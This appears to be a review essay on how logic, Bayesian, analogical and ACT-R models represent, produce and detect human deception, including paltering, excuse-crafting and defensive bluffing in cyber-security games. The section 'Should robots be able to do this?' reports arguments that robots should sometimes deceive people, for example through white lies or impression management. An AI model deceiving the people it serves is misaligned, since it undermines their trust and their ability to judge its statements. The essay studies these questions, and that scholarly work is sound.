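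For example, Ben might write a rule that people who call their car reliable normally drive it to work, and another that people who don't act as their words suggest are probably not truthful. If he adds the facts that Ana calls her car reliable but takes the bus, a solver would conclude that she is probably not truthful. If he then adds that she has broken her leg, and his rules list injuries as an exception, the solver would withdraw that conclusion. Existing solvers can run rules like these, whereas FIDE still needs an inference procedure.

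But these rules test whether Ana means what she says, and her statement about the wheels is sincere. To catch her paltering, Ben would need rules about what an honest seller would have mentioned instead.

### What an honest seller would have said

Ben can use probability to apply that expectation. Bayesian models of cooperative communication assume that a helpful speaker chooses evidence that will lead the listener to the truth, so the listener can learn from the choice as well as from the evidence. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) extends these models so that the listener also infers how helpful the speaker is.

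Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the gearbox is faulty, and Ana makes one true remark about the car. He expects any seller whose gearbox is sound to talk about the wheels half the time. If the gearbox is faulty, he expects a helpful seller to talk about the wheels only 10 percent of the time, because she would usually mention the fault, and an unhelpful seller to talk about them every time.

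If he is certain that Ana is helpful, her praise of the wheels reassures him about the gearbox. The probability of a fault is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.05

If he is less sure of her, the same remark has a different effect.

| Chance that Ana is unhelpful, before she speaks | Chance of a faulty gearbox, after she praises the wheels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 100% | 33% |

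The remark therefore misleads Ben only if he trusts her. If he is certain that she is unhelpful, it makes him more worried about the gearbox. In the middle case, his estimate of the chance that she is unhelpful also rises, from 50 to about 59 percent. He can reach this conclusion even though her statement is true and contradicts nothing he believes, a case in which the doctor's method would fail. But he needs a good idea of what honest and dishonest sellers usually say, and someone unfamiliar with the used-car trade may not have one.

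Ransom and colleagues were mainly interested in how speakers deal with such listeners. They point out that someone who wants to conceal the truth can lie, mislead, or say little of any use, and they report two studies of how people choose between misleading others and being uninformative. Misleading someone with true statements has the drawback of revealing some of the truth, so a speaker must consider how much they reveal.

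*Sensitivity to communicative norms when deceiving without lying* tested a computational model of this choice in an experiment. Participants wanted to hide the truth, but they had to reveal some information and could not lie. The experiment varied whether the other person expected cooperation. If so, participants found it acceptable to give informative but misleading evidence. Otherwise, they overwhelmingly preferred to be uninformative. This fits the calculation for Ben, since misleading evidence is a poor choice against a suspicious listener. However, the experiment studied how people hide the truth and didn't measure how well listeners detect misleading evidence.

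### How people palter

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering in negotiations. The experiments had more than 1,750 participants, according to Time. When the researchers asked experienced negotiators in an executive course at Harvard Business School whether they paltered, 52 percent admitted that they did (Los Angeles Times, 2016). The true figure may be higher, since people had to admit to misleading others, but executives who take a negotiation course may not be typical negotiators.

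Participants considered paltering more ethical than either lying or passively omitting relevant information. This ranking matches Sakama and colleagues' maxims, under which an agent should prefer a half-truth to silence. It also suggests that the scrupulous palterer whom FIDE misses may be common. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers says some of the studies suggest palterers feel less deceptive than liars, even though the effect on the listener is the same. He told the Los Angeles Times that negotiators would be mistaken to assume the people they mislead also think paltering isn't that bad.

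The 2014 working paper by Rogers and colleagues reports that paltering can help negotiators claim more value in a deal but also carries risks. One reason for caution is that a co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. The paper has a page on Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from, but being listed there doesn't mean that anything is wrong with a paper.

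If palterers feel little discomfort, Ben may not be able to tell much from Ana's manner. But experiments suggest that misleading people with the truth still takes effort. *The Art of Telling the Truth to Deceive* (Prodan and Visu-Petra, 2022) reviews brain-activity studies in which it was about as demanding as misleading them with falsehoods. One of these studies found that the intention to mislead made the task demanding, whether or not the statement was true.

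But the participants in these studies were double-bluffing, like the traveller to Pinsk. They told the truth because they expected their opponents to disbelieve it, and often they only pressed a button or indicated which hand held a coin. Ana, by contrast, expects Ben to believe her about the wheels. Prodan and Visu-Petra distinguish double bluffs from paltering in the same way. They also argue that a palterer's intention is less clear, since the furniture maker may have said "thank you" only to be polite, and they cite a philosopher who regards paltering as withholding information rather than as deception.

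### Should robots be able to do this?

In *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, a chapter they discussed with Gizmodo in 2017, Bridewell and Isaac argue that robots working with people will need to recognise deception and sometimes to practise it. To do either, a robot would need a theory of mind and representations of standing norms and of the motives that can outrank them.

Their reasons for letting robots deceive are partly social. People compliment a colleague's haircut whether or not they like it, to show that they care about the colleague. Bridewell calls other cases *impression management*. For example, a worker might go along with a supervisor's plan so as not to hurt their chances of promotion, or say that a job will take three times as long as expected, which makes the worker look efficient but also leaves time for problems. He and Paul Bello had discussed this subject in *Impression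 Management, Mindshaping and the Social Function of Fibbing*, written for the 2015 AAAI symposium. *Mindshaping* is a philosophical term for the ways people influence one another to think and behave as their group expects.

Isaac also argues that a robot may have to deceive in order to protect someone. If a murderer asks where his intended victim is, a robot that can't lie can at best stay silent, when a lie could send him the wrong way.

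Gizmodo's interviewer objected that it is alarming for a machine without consciousness to deliberately give people false beliefs. Isaac replied that consciousness matters only for what it enables people to do, such as question their own actions or feel empathy, and that a robot with components that served the same functions would be no more dangerous than a human liar. This reply depends on someone building those components. The three capacities that Bridewell and Isaac describe would let a robot represent a goal that outranks honesty, but they don't determine which goals should outrank it.

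Bridewell argued that nobody has to believe what a robot says, because people evaluate information before they accept it. That evaluation offers less protection against paltering, because a careful listener can check every statement, find it true, and still be misled.

People's reactions seem to depend on what a robot lies about. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports a study in which almost 500 people judged three scenarios with deceptive robots. They accepted a robot lying about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not a robot lying about its own capabilities. This is a difficulty for Bridewell, who wants robots to express emotions so that they can communicate well, but acknowledges that a robot signaling human-like emotions would be deceptive.

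## How could reasoning by analogy produce and detect deception?

Suppose a friend of Ben's once bought a car from a man who talked only about the paintwork, and the engine failed a week later. Ana's praise for the wheels might remind Ben of that car and make him suspicious enough to ask about the gearbox, even though her remark contradicts nothing he believes and he has no rule about sellers who praise wheels.

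Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks people do most of their explaining and predicting by analogy, comparing a situation with ones they remember. In *Analogical Abduction and Prediction* (2015), a paper from AAAI's symposium on deceptive machines, he proposes that deception works by corrupting this process. (Abduction means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation.) According to Fowler and colleagues, he argues that deception necessarily attacks the victim's ability to predict.

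The proposal relies on three programs that Forbus and his colleagues had already built to simulate human analogies. One matches two descriptions, another retrieves similar cases from memory, and the third merges cases into generalisations.

### Matching two situations

All three programs follow the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, in which people or objects in two situations correspond if they play the same role, even if they have nothing else in common. If Ben later sells the car to his sister, he corresponds to Ana in the earlier sale, not to himself.

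The matching program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), dates from 1986 and is still in use, according to Gentner and Forbus (2025). It takes two descriptions written as formulas. In Forbus's example, the remembered case is "Fred was angry because his phone was stolen" and the new one is "George was furious." Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, describe three stages, which would go roughly like this for Fred and George:

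1. SME pairs statements that use the same relation or attribute. It normally requires an exact match, so someone or something must first rewrite "angry" and "furious" in terms of a shared concept, such as feeling anger. SME can then pair Fred's anger with George's, and so Fred with George.
2. SME groups the pairs into consistent clusters. Each item in one description can match only one item in the other, and if two statements match, the people and objects in them must match too. Here there is only one cluster.
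3. SME merges compatible clusters into an overall match, starting with the one that has the highest score. It then copies over anything in the remembered case that is connected to the matched part but missing from the new one. A theft caused Fred's anger, so SME conjectures that a theft caused George's.

Nobody has mentioned a phone belonging to George, so SME adds a placeholder, which one can read as "something like Fred's phone".

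The theft is only a guess, since George might be furious about a parking ticket. SME scores each match by how well the two structures fit, not by whether the conclusion is true. It gives higher scores to matches in which relations such as "causes" connect many facts.

Ben's memory of his friend's car has more of this structure. The seller praised the paintwork to keep the buyer from asking about the engine. Ana is also praising one part of a car she is selling, so SME could generate the conjecture that she wants to keep Ben from asking about something like an engine. Isaac and Bridewell's framework, FIDE, could represent this suspicion but didn't explain how Ben would come to have it, which analogy could do, provided he remembers the right case.

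### Finding a case to compare

Ben remembers too many situations to compare each one in detail with Ana's remark. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, modelled how people might narrow them down. The program, whose name stands for "many are called but few are chosen", works in two stages.

The MAC stage counts how often each relation and attribute occurs in a description and ignores who does what to whom. To compare two descriptions, it multiplies their counts for each relation or attribute and adds the products. The FAC stage then runs SME on the few cases with the highest totals.

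The first stage can miss distinctions that matter a great deal in deception. Compare two descriptions of a sale:

- **A successful lie:** Ana says the gearbox is sound. She believes it is faulty. Ben believes it is sound.
- **An honest claim that fails to convince:** Ana says the gearbox is sound. She believes it is sound. Ben believes it is faulty.

Both descriptions contain one "says", two "believes", two "sound" and one "faulty". MAC adjusts the totals for the length of the descriptions, so these two get a score of 1, the highest possible. SME can distinguish them because it can't match all three statements at once. If it pairs Ana with Ana, the beliefs don't match. If it pairs the beliefs, Ana in one sale corresponds to Ben in the other, and what she says has no counterpart.

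Gentner and her colleagues had people read 32 stories and, about a week later, 20 new ones that resembled some of the originals in different ways. The participants wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Forbus, Gentner and Law gave MAC/FAC a similar task, with 36 stories in its memory and nine new ones.

| What the new story shared with the old one | Share of old stories people recalled | Average number MAC/FAC retrieved per new story |
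|---|---|---|
| Events, characters and objects, and causes | 56% | 0.78 |
| Events, and characters and objects | 53% | 0.44 |
| Events and causes | 12% | 0.22 |
| Events only | 9% | 0 |

The tasks were so different that only the order of the results can be compared, and that order is the same for people and the program. People mostly recalled stories about similar characters and objects. But when asked which pairs of stories would support good inferences, they chose the ones with similar causes and rejected many of the comparisons that had come to mind most easily.

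This pattern suggests why a familiar trick can work again in a new setting. Ben may know that some estate agents praise a kitchen to distract buyers from the damp, but not think of this when Ana praises her wheels. A deceiver can also use surface details to remind people of honest cases, as advertisers do when they make an envelope look official.

A warning might help people detect deception. In an experiment that Forbus and colleagues describe, people read a story and then tried to solve a problem with the same underlying structure. About 30 percent solved it unprompted, compared with 80 to 90 percent of those who were told to think about the story.

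### Estimating how often people lie

The third program, SAGE (Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine), builds generalisations from cases. As McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) describe in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, SAGE first uses MAC/FAC to find the stored case or generalisation most similar to a new case. If the similarity is above a set threshold, SAGE merges the two. Otherwise, it stores the new case separately.

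When SAGE merges two cases, it gives each fact a probability based on how many of the cases contain it. Suppose two colleagues both arrive late and blame the traffic, but only one is carrying coffee. In the merged description, the lateness and the excuse have a probability of 1 and the coffee has a probability of 0.5. As SAGE adds more cases, incidental details like the coffee become less probable, and it eventually drops them.

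Forbus proposes storing each case of cause and effect twice, once for explanation and once for prediction. One way is to group the explanation copies by effect and the prediction copies by cause. Suppose Ben remembers 20 occasions when someone was angry, three of them because of a theft. When he meets an angry person, he can estimate a 15 percent chance that a theft is the reason. If he remembers four thefts, three of which angered the victim, he can estimate a 75 percent chance that the next victim will be angry.

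Lies can be stored in the same way. If ten colleagues have blamed traffic for being late and Ben later learned that two of them had overslept, he can estimate a 20 percent chance that the next person to blame traffic is lying. A colleague planning to lie would use past cases to estimate how often listeners accepted this excuse.

### What makes a good excuse

Forbus recommends three qualities in an excuse, and each follows from how the victim's memory works.

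The excuse should be familiar to the victim. If Ben can easily recall people who were late because of traffic, the excuse fits those cases and gives him an explanation. If someone tells him that a swan was blocking the front door, he may not recall a similar case and may start asking questions.

A false excuse should not yet be a stereotype. When enough people have used the same excuse dishonestly, their cases merge into a generalisation that includes the lie. A teacher who hears that a dog ate the homework will think of other pupils who said so rather than of dogs.

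The excuse should also be hard to check, because a victim who finds evidence against it has to look for another explanation, and an obvious one is that the deceiver lied.

The first two qualities conflict, because each time victims later see through an excuse, it becomes both more familiar and more of a stereotype. How good an excuse is therefore depends on who hears it. If Ana falsely tells Ben that another buyer is coming at four o'clock, he can't easily check, and he may well believe her if this is his first car, but someone who has bought ten cars has probably heard this excuse before.

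Deceivers can also exploit predictions without saying anything. Forbus gives the example of a thief who takes a laptop out of a bag and puts in something of similar weight. When the owner picks up the bag, it feels as heavy as expected, so the owner has nothing to explain and doesn't look inside. The thief has time to get away without having to give the owner a new belief, because the owner still believes the laptop is in the bag.

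### Analogy or rules?

Forbus (2021) points out in *A Computational Perspective on Some Cognitive Illusions* that logical rules are better at capturing what is possible or impossible than what is typical. Deceivers often exploit what is typical. Ben assumes that a careful seller would mention a serious fault, and this holds in most of the sales he knows about. Someone modelling him in logic has to write this assumption as a default, with its exceptions, whereas an analogical model can take it from his memories.

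A remembered case is useful even if it is incomplete. The guard robot in Fowler and colleagues' event-calculus example needed a rule for each step of the thief's reasoning. With analogy, the robot would need to remember only one earlier visitor who left on hearing that the key was elsewhere to predict that the next one might leave too. In an analogical model, Ana could also hide the gearbox fault in forty pages of service records, as long as nothing in them reminded Ben of a similar fault.

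But analogy can't guarantee that Ben will drop a conclusion when he learns that a garage refused to certify the rest of the car, as a programmer can in a logic with default rules. In MAC/FAC, the refusal would be one more fact in the description of the sale, and it might or might not change which case the model retrieves.

Analogy also doesn't define lying, bullshit or paltering. SME can match statements about what people believe and intend, so it could tell the three apart if its cases included such statements. But somebody has to add them, and the logicians' definitions are still useful for that.

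Researchers who write the descriptions by hand can also choose wording that makes the match succeed, often without noticing. Forbus and colleagues call this tailorability and consider it a serious problem in research on analogy. They prefer to have other programs produce the descriptions from text or drawings. The example of Fred and George raises the same concern, since it works only if the two descriptions express the men's anger in the same terms.

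The two approaches can work together. FIRE, the reasoning engine that Forbus's group uses, applies rules as well as analogies and records which assumptions each conclusion depends on. If Ben reasoned like FIRE and found out that Ana had lied about the other buyer, he would automatically stop believing that he had to decide by four o'clock, unless he had another reason to believe it.

### Problems with learning from memory

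Forbus leaves several questions open, including where the probabilities should come from. Counting cases is simple, but people rarely find out about the lies that fool them, so they will underestimate how often others lie, especially when the liars are skilled. If four of Ben's ten colleagues had overslept and he caught only two, his estimate would be 20 percent instead of 40.

Another question is how finely to divide the cases. If Ben treats "traffic on the ring road" and "traffic near the school" as different excuses, he will have too few examples of each to estimate anything, but if he lumps together every excuse for being late, he can't learn that some are more suspicious than others. In SAGE, the similarity threshold partly determines how finely cases are divided. McLure and colleagues set it at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, for sketches of everyday objects, but nobody knows what it should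 be for excuses.

McLure and colleagues also describe a way to separate categories that look alike. Their program searches for near-misses, which are pairs of similar examples with different labels, such as an arch and a bridge. It uses the differences between them to work out what each category requires or rules out. This raised its best accuracy from 62 to 77 percent at distinguishing features such as bays and straits on maps from a strategy game. True and false excuses are near-misses too, but if the lie is good, they may differ only in what the speaker believes, which the listener can't see.

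The third question is how a program should use stories. People learn about thefts, affairs and frauds largely from stories, and a program could collect cases much faster by reading than from its own experience. But stories give a skewed picture of life because they leave out most ordinary, truthful conversation. A program that learned from crime novels would greatly overestimate how often people lie, and might predict far more elaborate lies than people usually tell.

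### Later work on other minds

Forbus's group later studied related abilities. Rabkina and Forbus (2016) proposed in *An Analogical Model of Pretense* that pretending also works by matching structures and filling in what is missing. Pretending isn't deception when everyone involved knows about it, but both require keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. Rabkina's later experiments used the analogy programs to model how people learn a theory of mind from examples, and to infer other agents' goals.

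Forbus's 2021 paper applies analogy to three common reasoning errors, all of which a deceiver could exploit. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment or model of a deceiver.

*Mirroring* means assuming that other people think as we do. Forbus suggests that it could arise if a reasoner stored its own experiences together with everyone else's. When Ben wonders why Ana mentioned the wheels, he might then recall that he praised the brakes of a bicycle he was selling simply because they were good. Keeping separate collections of cases for different people or cultures would reduce the problem, but Ben has no collection for a stranger like Ana.

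*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. In MAC/FAC, it could arise when the first case retrieved leads to new conclusions, which are then used to search for the next case. If Ana's praise first reminds Ben of an honest seller, he becomes more likely to think of other honest sellers. Forbus remedies this by storing these conclusions in a separate context, much as Fahlman proposed for a victim's beliefs, and searching again using only the original facts.

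The third error is continuing to rely on *misinformation*. In one experiment, people read a story that mentioned "the mythical high civilization that sank into the sea, Pompeii". When asked soon afterwards which mythical city had sunk, some said Pompeii instead of Atlantis. Others answered correctly but took longer than people who had read a version without the error. Other studies found that people keep using false information even after a correction.

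Forbus suggests that people answer such questions by unconsciously retrieving a similar recent case, which may be the story they have just read. He predicts that the error could recur for up to several days and would be more common when the new situation closely resembles the story. His programs can't yet reproduce this because MAC/FAC and SAGE, unlike the cognitive architecture ACT-R, don't account for how recent a memory is. If he is right, exposing a lie may not undo its effects. Ben could learn that there was never another buyer and still feel hurried the next time he looks at a car.

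Forbus's proposal about deception seems never to have been implemented. The uses of SME that Gentner and Forbus list in 2025 include visual puzzles, textbook problems and an information kiosk at their university, but not deception. The Qualitative Reasoning Group's *Structure-Mapping Engine, Version 4* provides the program's source code and examples, so researchers elsewhere could try the proposal.

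Researchers could start by testing the advice on excuses, which implies a prediction about people as well as programs. People should believe an excuse more readily as it becomes familiar, then less readily once they associate it with liars. An experiment could vary how often participants had heard an excuse and how often it had turned out to be false. If repeated exposure made people trust an excuse less even when it had always been true, that would be evidence against Forbus's explanation.

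## What do cognitive architectures predict about people facing deception?

People usually recall a lie from yesterday more easily than one from ten years ago, while Forbus's programs recall both equally easily. The cognitive architecture ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) reproduces this limit of human memory, along with many other human limits. Psychologists use it to build models of particular tasks. They run a model many times, treating each run as a participant, and compare the results with people's behavior.

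Two of these models concern deception. One simulates people judging whether others are lying, and the other simulates attackers on a computer network whose defender sometimes bluffs.

### From memories to a decision

ACT-R contains memories and "if … then" rules that act on them. Each memory has an activation, which determines how likely the model is to retrieve it. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, calculate activation roughly as follows:

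A = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …) + M + ε

Each t is the time since one occurrence of the experience, so activation rises when an experience is repeated and falls as it gets older. The decay rate, d, is normally 0.5. M is zero if the memory matches the current situation perfectly, and negative if it doesn't. The last term, ε, is random noise, so two people with the same past can make different decisions.

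The probability of retrieving memory i depends on how active it is compared with the others:

P_i = e^(A_i) / (e^(A_1) + e^(A_2) + …)

Instance-based learning theory uses these memories to explain decisions. To estimate what an action will bring, a person *blends* the outcomes of similar past actions, which for numbers means taking an average weighted by the retrieval probabilities:

V = P_1 V_1 + P_2 V_2 + …

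Suppose Ben buys cars to resell, and has three times believed a seller who said that the gearbox was sound. He made £800 on the car he bought a month ago, lost £500 on one from four months ago, and lost £900 on one from sixteen months ago. If we ignore noise and assume that all three memories match equally well, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. His expected profit from believing the next seller is

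(1 × 800 − 0.5 × 500 − 0.25 × 900) / 1.75 ≈ £186

Walking away would earn Ben nothing, so he buys, even though believing sellers has cost him an average of £200 a car. If the £900 loss had been his most recent result and the £800 profit his oldest, he would expect to lose about £543 and would walk away. A swindler could therefore profit from dealing honestly with Ben once before cheating him.

### Judging whether someone is lying

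People are poor at telling lies from truths, and they believe others more often than they should if half of what they hear is false. Street, in *ALIED*, proposes that this "truth bias", which psychologists often treat as an error, comes from making informed guesses. His Adaptive Lie Detector theory distinguishes cues about a particular statement from general knowledge about the situation. People could rely on a strong cue alone, but real cues are weak, so they fall back on what they know about the situation, and in most situations people tell the truth.

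In *Inferring Others’ Hidden Thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested this on 80 people. They told participants about an earlier study in which trivia players had a chance to cheat and later denied doing so. The researchers had invented this study, which let them decide how often each cue accompanied an honest denial.

Participants learned about four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice and silent pauses, in blocks of 40 trials each. On every trial, they saw that a player had shown the cue, judged whether the player was lying, and learned whether they were right. Depending on the cue, between 20 and 80 percent of the players who showed it were honest. The researchers then told half the participants that the quiz had been easy, so most players hadn't needed to cheat, and told the rest that it had been hard, so most had cheated and lied. Everyone then judged another 80 players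 without feedback.

When half the players who showed a cue had been honest, making the cue uninformative, participants judged 67 percent of denials true if they had heard that the quiz was easy and 41 percent if they had heard that it was hard. The two groups differed less when the cue was more informative.

A Bayesian formula that combines the cue with the context produces a similar pattern. It fitted the data best with the context set at about 60 percent reliable. For an uninformative cue, the formula then gives 60 percent "true" judgments for the easy quiz and 40 percent for the hard one. For a cue that was honest 80 percent of the time, it gives 86 and 73 percent.

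However, people might use only the more informative source. Street and colleagues compared this explanation with the one in which people combine both sources. The combining explanation fitted the averages somewhat better, with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points against 9.4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two explanations fitted individual participants about equally well.

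### How the lie-detection model works

Unlike these two explanations, the ACT-R model in Peebles and Street's (2024) *Combining individuating and context-general cues in lie detection* describes what happens in memory. It has 15 rules and starts with two facts: easy games go with honesty, and hard games go with lying.

During training, the model is given a cue and searches for a memory of whether it goes with truth or lies. If it retrieves nothing, it guesses. Feedback then strengthens the memory of the correct answer. By the end, the model has two memories for each cue, one for "truth" and one for "lie". If a cue went with lies in 32 of 40 trials, or 80 percent, the model retrieves the "lie" memory about 93 percent of the time. It thus exaggerates how strongly the cue is linked to lies, as people often do when they learn probabilities from feedback.

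Before the test, the model receives information about how hard the quiz was and retrieves the answer associated with that difficulty. It then searches for a memory that matches both the cue on the screen and this expected answer. If the quiz was easy, the expected answer is "truth", so every "lie" memory is a partial mismatch and loses activation, and "truth" memories are retrieved more often. When a cue usually went with honesty, its "truth" memory was already likely to be retrieved, so the lost activation makes little difference.

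Peebles and Street ran the model 150 times for each version of the quiz. For the easy quiz, its average judgments differed from people's by about 8 percentage points and accounted for 92 percent of the variation between cues. For the hard quiz, the difference was about 4 points, and the model's judgments accounted for 98 percent of the variation.

The fit is close, but Peebles and Street adjusted three parameters to get it. They also turned off partial matching during training, for simplicity, and turned it on for the test, where it produces the effect of context. The model therefore shows that ordinary memory processes *could* explain the experiment. They also take it as support for the view that people combine both sources of information, but they didn't build a rival model that uses only one.

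Their explanation also fits the theory less well than it appears to. In the model, hearing that the quiz was easy makes more difference the more often a cue went with lying. But according to the theory, context should matter less when the evidence is good, and a cue that went with lying 80 percent of the time is good evidence. The experiment can't settle this, because every participant was told that the quiz was either easy or hard, so we don't know how people would have judged the same cues without that information.

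The model also has only two answers, "truth" and "lie". If Ben used it to judge Ana's praise for the wheels, "truth" would be correct, but he could still end up with a faulty gearbox.

### The Insider Attack Game

Cranford and colleagues studied how people respond to a possible bluff. In their Insider Attack Game, the player plays an employee who tries to steal data from one of six computers. Two security analysts each monitor one computer at a time. For each computer, the player sees the reward for an undetected attack, the penalty for getting caught, and how often the analysts monitor it.

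After picking a computer, the player may see a warning that someone is monitoring it. The player then attacks or withdraws. Attacking an unmonitored computer earns the reward, attacking a monitored one brings the penalty, and withdrawing scores zero.

Monitored computers always trigger a warning, but some unmonitored ones do too. An algorithm from game theory sets the proportion of unmonitored computers that trigger a false warning. If m is the probability that an analyst is monitoring the computer, the proportion is

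(penalty × m / reward) / (1 − m)

The last column of this table shows the formula's results for the first round. The fourth column shows what an attack would earn on average if there were no warnings.

| Reward | Penalty | Chance of monitoring | Average gain from attacking | False warnings when unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 22% | 1.3 | 14% |
| 8 | 5 | 51% | 1.4 | 65% |
| 9 | 9 | 42% | 1.4 | 72% |
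| 9 | 10 | 40% | 1.4 | 74% |
| 2 | 6 | 8% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 5 | 5 | 36% | 1.4 | 56% |

At the last computer, for example, the player meets an analyst in 36 of 100 attempts and sees a true warning each time. A false warning appears in 36 of the other 64 attempts. A warning is therefore true half the time, and because the reward equals the penalty, attacking after a warning gains nothing on average. The algorithm is based on the assumption that a perfectly rational player will then withdraw. In practice, it breaks the tie by making attacking very slightly worse than withdrawing.

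A perfectly rational player who knew all this would not be deceived in the ordinary sense. On seeing the warning, they would correctly think there was a 50 percent chance of an analyst. The defence would stop them by not revealing which warnings were false.

### How often people attacked

Cranford and colleagues recruited players online and paid them according to their scores. Each played four rounds of 25 trials. About a third of players never saw warnings. Another third saw true and false warnings, and the rest also learned how often the warning for the chosen computer was false.

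| Condition | Players | Attacks by people | Attacks by a perfectly rational player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 98.4% | 100% |
| True and false warnings | 98 | 79.4% | 33% |
| The same, with the rate of false warnings given | 96 | 81.1% | 33% |

The warnings reduced attacks, including attacks on unmonitored computers. But people attacked more often than the 67 percent predicted for a rational player who received only true warnings. After seeing a warning, they attacked almost three-quarters of the time, about equally often whether the warning was true or false. Telling people how often warnings were false made no significant difference.

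The ACT-R model of an attacker first blends its memories to estimate the value of attacking each computer, and picks the computer with the highest estimate. If a warning appears, the model blends its memories of attacking after a warning, and attacks if the result is above zero. The second step leaves out the computer's reward and penalty because the warning covers them on the screen.

Across 1,000 runs, the model's attack rate in the second condition typically differed from people's by 4 percentage points on each trial. It also reproduced the range of behaviour, from players who usually withdrew to players who almost always attacked, without separate settings for different kinds of people. In the third condition, the model used the information about false warnings and attacked less often than people did, with a typical error of 13 points. A version that did not use this information matched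 these players much better, which suggests that they ignored it.

### Why bluffing worked less well than predicted

The defence makes attacking after a warning worth almost zero, so a small overestimate of that value is enough to make someone attack. In the model, players overestimate it partly because recent and repeated wins weigh more in memory. Players who attack despite a warning and win learn that they can ignore warnings, while those who withdraw never find out whether the warning was true.

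A stronger effect comes from the model storing both the outcome of each attack and the outcome it had predicted. If it predicted a gain of 2 points and lost 5, the two memories average −1.5, so the loss reduces later attacks less than it should. Cranford and colleagues describe this as a form of confirmation bias. An earlier version stored only outcomes and attacked after about half of the warnings, well below the human rate. Storing predictions as well closed most of the gap.

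However, people's behaviour may be less irrational than it looks. If attacking and withdrawing are worth almost the same, a player loses almost nothing by attacking every time. The prediction that rational players never attack after a warning then depends on how they choose between two nearly equal options. Players' total scores didn't differ between the three conditions, so ignoring warnings doesn't seem to have lowered their scores much. A defence that made attacking clearly unprofitable would better test whether people's memories mislead them.

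The game is also far simpler than a real break-in. Players were online workers with a few dollars at stake and 100 chances to learn, while a real intruder may make only a few attempts and could go to prison.

### Warnings adapted to one attacker

If belief in the warnings wears off, a defender could try to restore it. In *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues tried this by varying the warnings according to each player's past decisions. Every ten trials, their program chose between using only true warnings and returning to the mixture of true and false ones.

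The program first estimates how likely the player is to attack after a warning:

(W + L) / (W + L + D)

W, L and D are the player's past wins, losses and withdrawals. As in ACT-R, each event is weighted by t^−0.5, where t is the number of trials since it happened. A player who attacked one trial ago and withdrew four trials ago has an estimated chance of attacking of 1 / 1.5, or 67 percent. The program then predicts how much ten trials of true warnings would lower that chance. Unmonitored computers have no warnings during a truthful period, so the program uses one only if it predicts that the period will prevent more attacks later than it allows now.

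The ACT-R model predicted that adapting the warnings to each player's behavior would work well. The 99 people who played attacked less than under the fixed scheme, but the defender's score improved only slightly. About 44 percent of the players attacked at least 95 percent of the time. The program responded by giving them almost only true warnings, which they also ignored. The model accurately predicted the behavior of the other 56 percent.

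This experiment was a harder test than the first because the researchers made their prediction before they collected the data. The model failed for nearly half the players. Many of these players wrote afterwards that they had ignored the warnings, and a version of the model that ignored warnings attacked on 96 percent of trials, much like these players. The researchers suggest that the defender could also change which computers the analysts monitor, so that people who ignore warnings lose more often when they attack after one and perhaps start paying attention. Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) later designed another scheme, Confusion Signaling, to cope with uncertainty in how attackers process information.

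More recent work uses a wider range of biases. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) plans deception against attackers who update their beliefs badly, including ones who ignore how common something is and judge only by the latest evidence. Suppose one computer in ten is a decoy, and a certain sign appears on 80 percent of decoys and 20 percent of real computers. A computer with the sign has a 31 percent chance of being a decoy, but this kind of attacker would estimate 80 percent. A defender could therefore protect a real computer by adding the sign to it.

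*A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) points out that commercial decoy products don't track an attacker's cognitive state. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) suggests one way to represent that state. It combines the attacker's belief, scepticism and experience with the decoy's quality to estimate how likely the attacker is to engage with the decoy. It leaves the use of experimental data to future work.

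*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) reports experiments that tried to trigger biases in people attacking a practice network. One measure was the time and number of commands attackers took before first trying to gain greater control of a machine. The paper's conclusion lists cognitive models of individual attackers as future work, although Cranford and colleagues had tried adapting warnings to individuals in their much simpler game by 2020.

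### What happens in the liar's mind?

Both ACT-R models simulate the person facing a deception. The trivia players are fictitious, and an algorithm decides when to send false warnings. Neither model includes anyone like Ana, who has to hold back what she knows and think of something else to say.

Jeffrey Walczyk's Activation-Decision-Construction Model describes how people answer questions with lies. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) divides the process into three steps.

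1. The question brings the truth to Ana's mind, usually automatically.
2. She decides whether to lie. If she does, she has to suppress the true answer.
3. She constructs a plausible lie, preferably by changing the truth only a little. For example, she might say that the gearbox used to stick but a garage has fixed it.

If Ana has prepared her answer, she only has to remember to lie and recall what she planned to say, which takes less effort.

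In experiments by Walczyk's group, participants reported that the truth came to mind automatically and interfered with lying. They had the most trouble lying about facts they were used to stating truthfully. Deciding whether to lie and constructing the lie both added to the mental effort.

The theory is verbal, so it predicts which lies should be harder but not how much longer they should take. ACT-R could help predict the extra time, since a fact that Ana has often stated would have a high activation and so compete strongly with the lie. But a model of Ana would also need rules for deciding to lie and for inventing a plausible answer.

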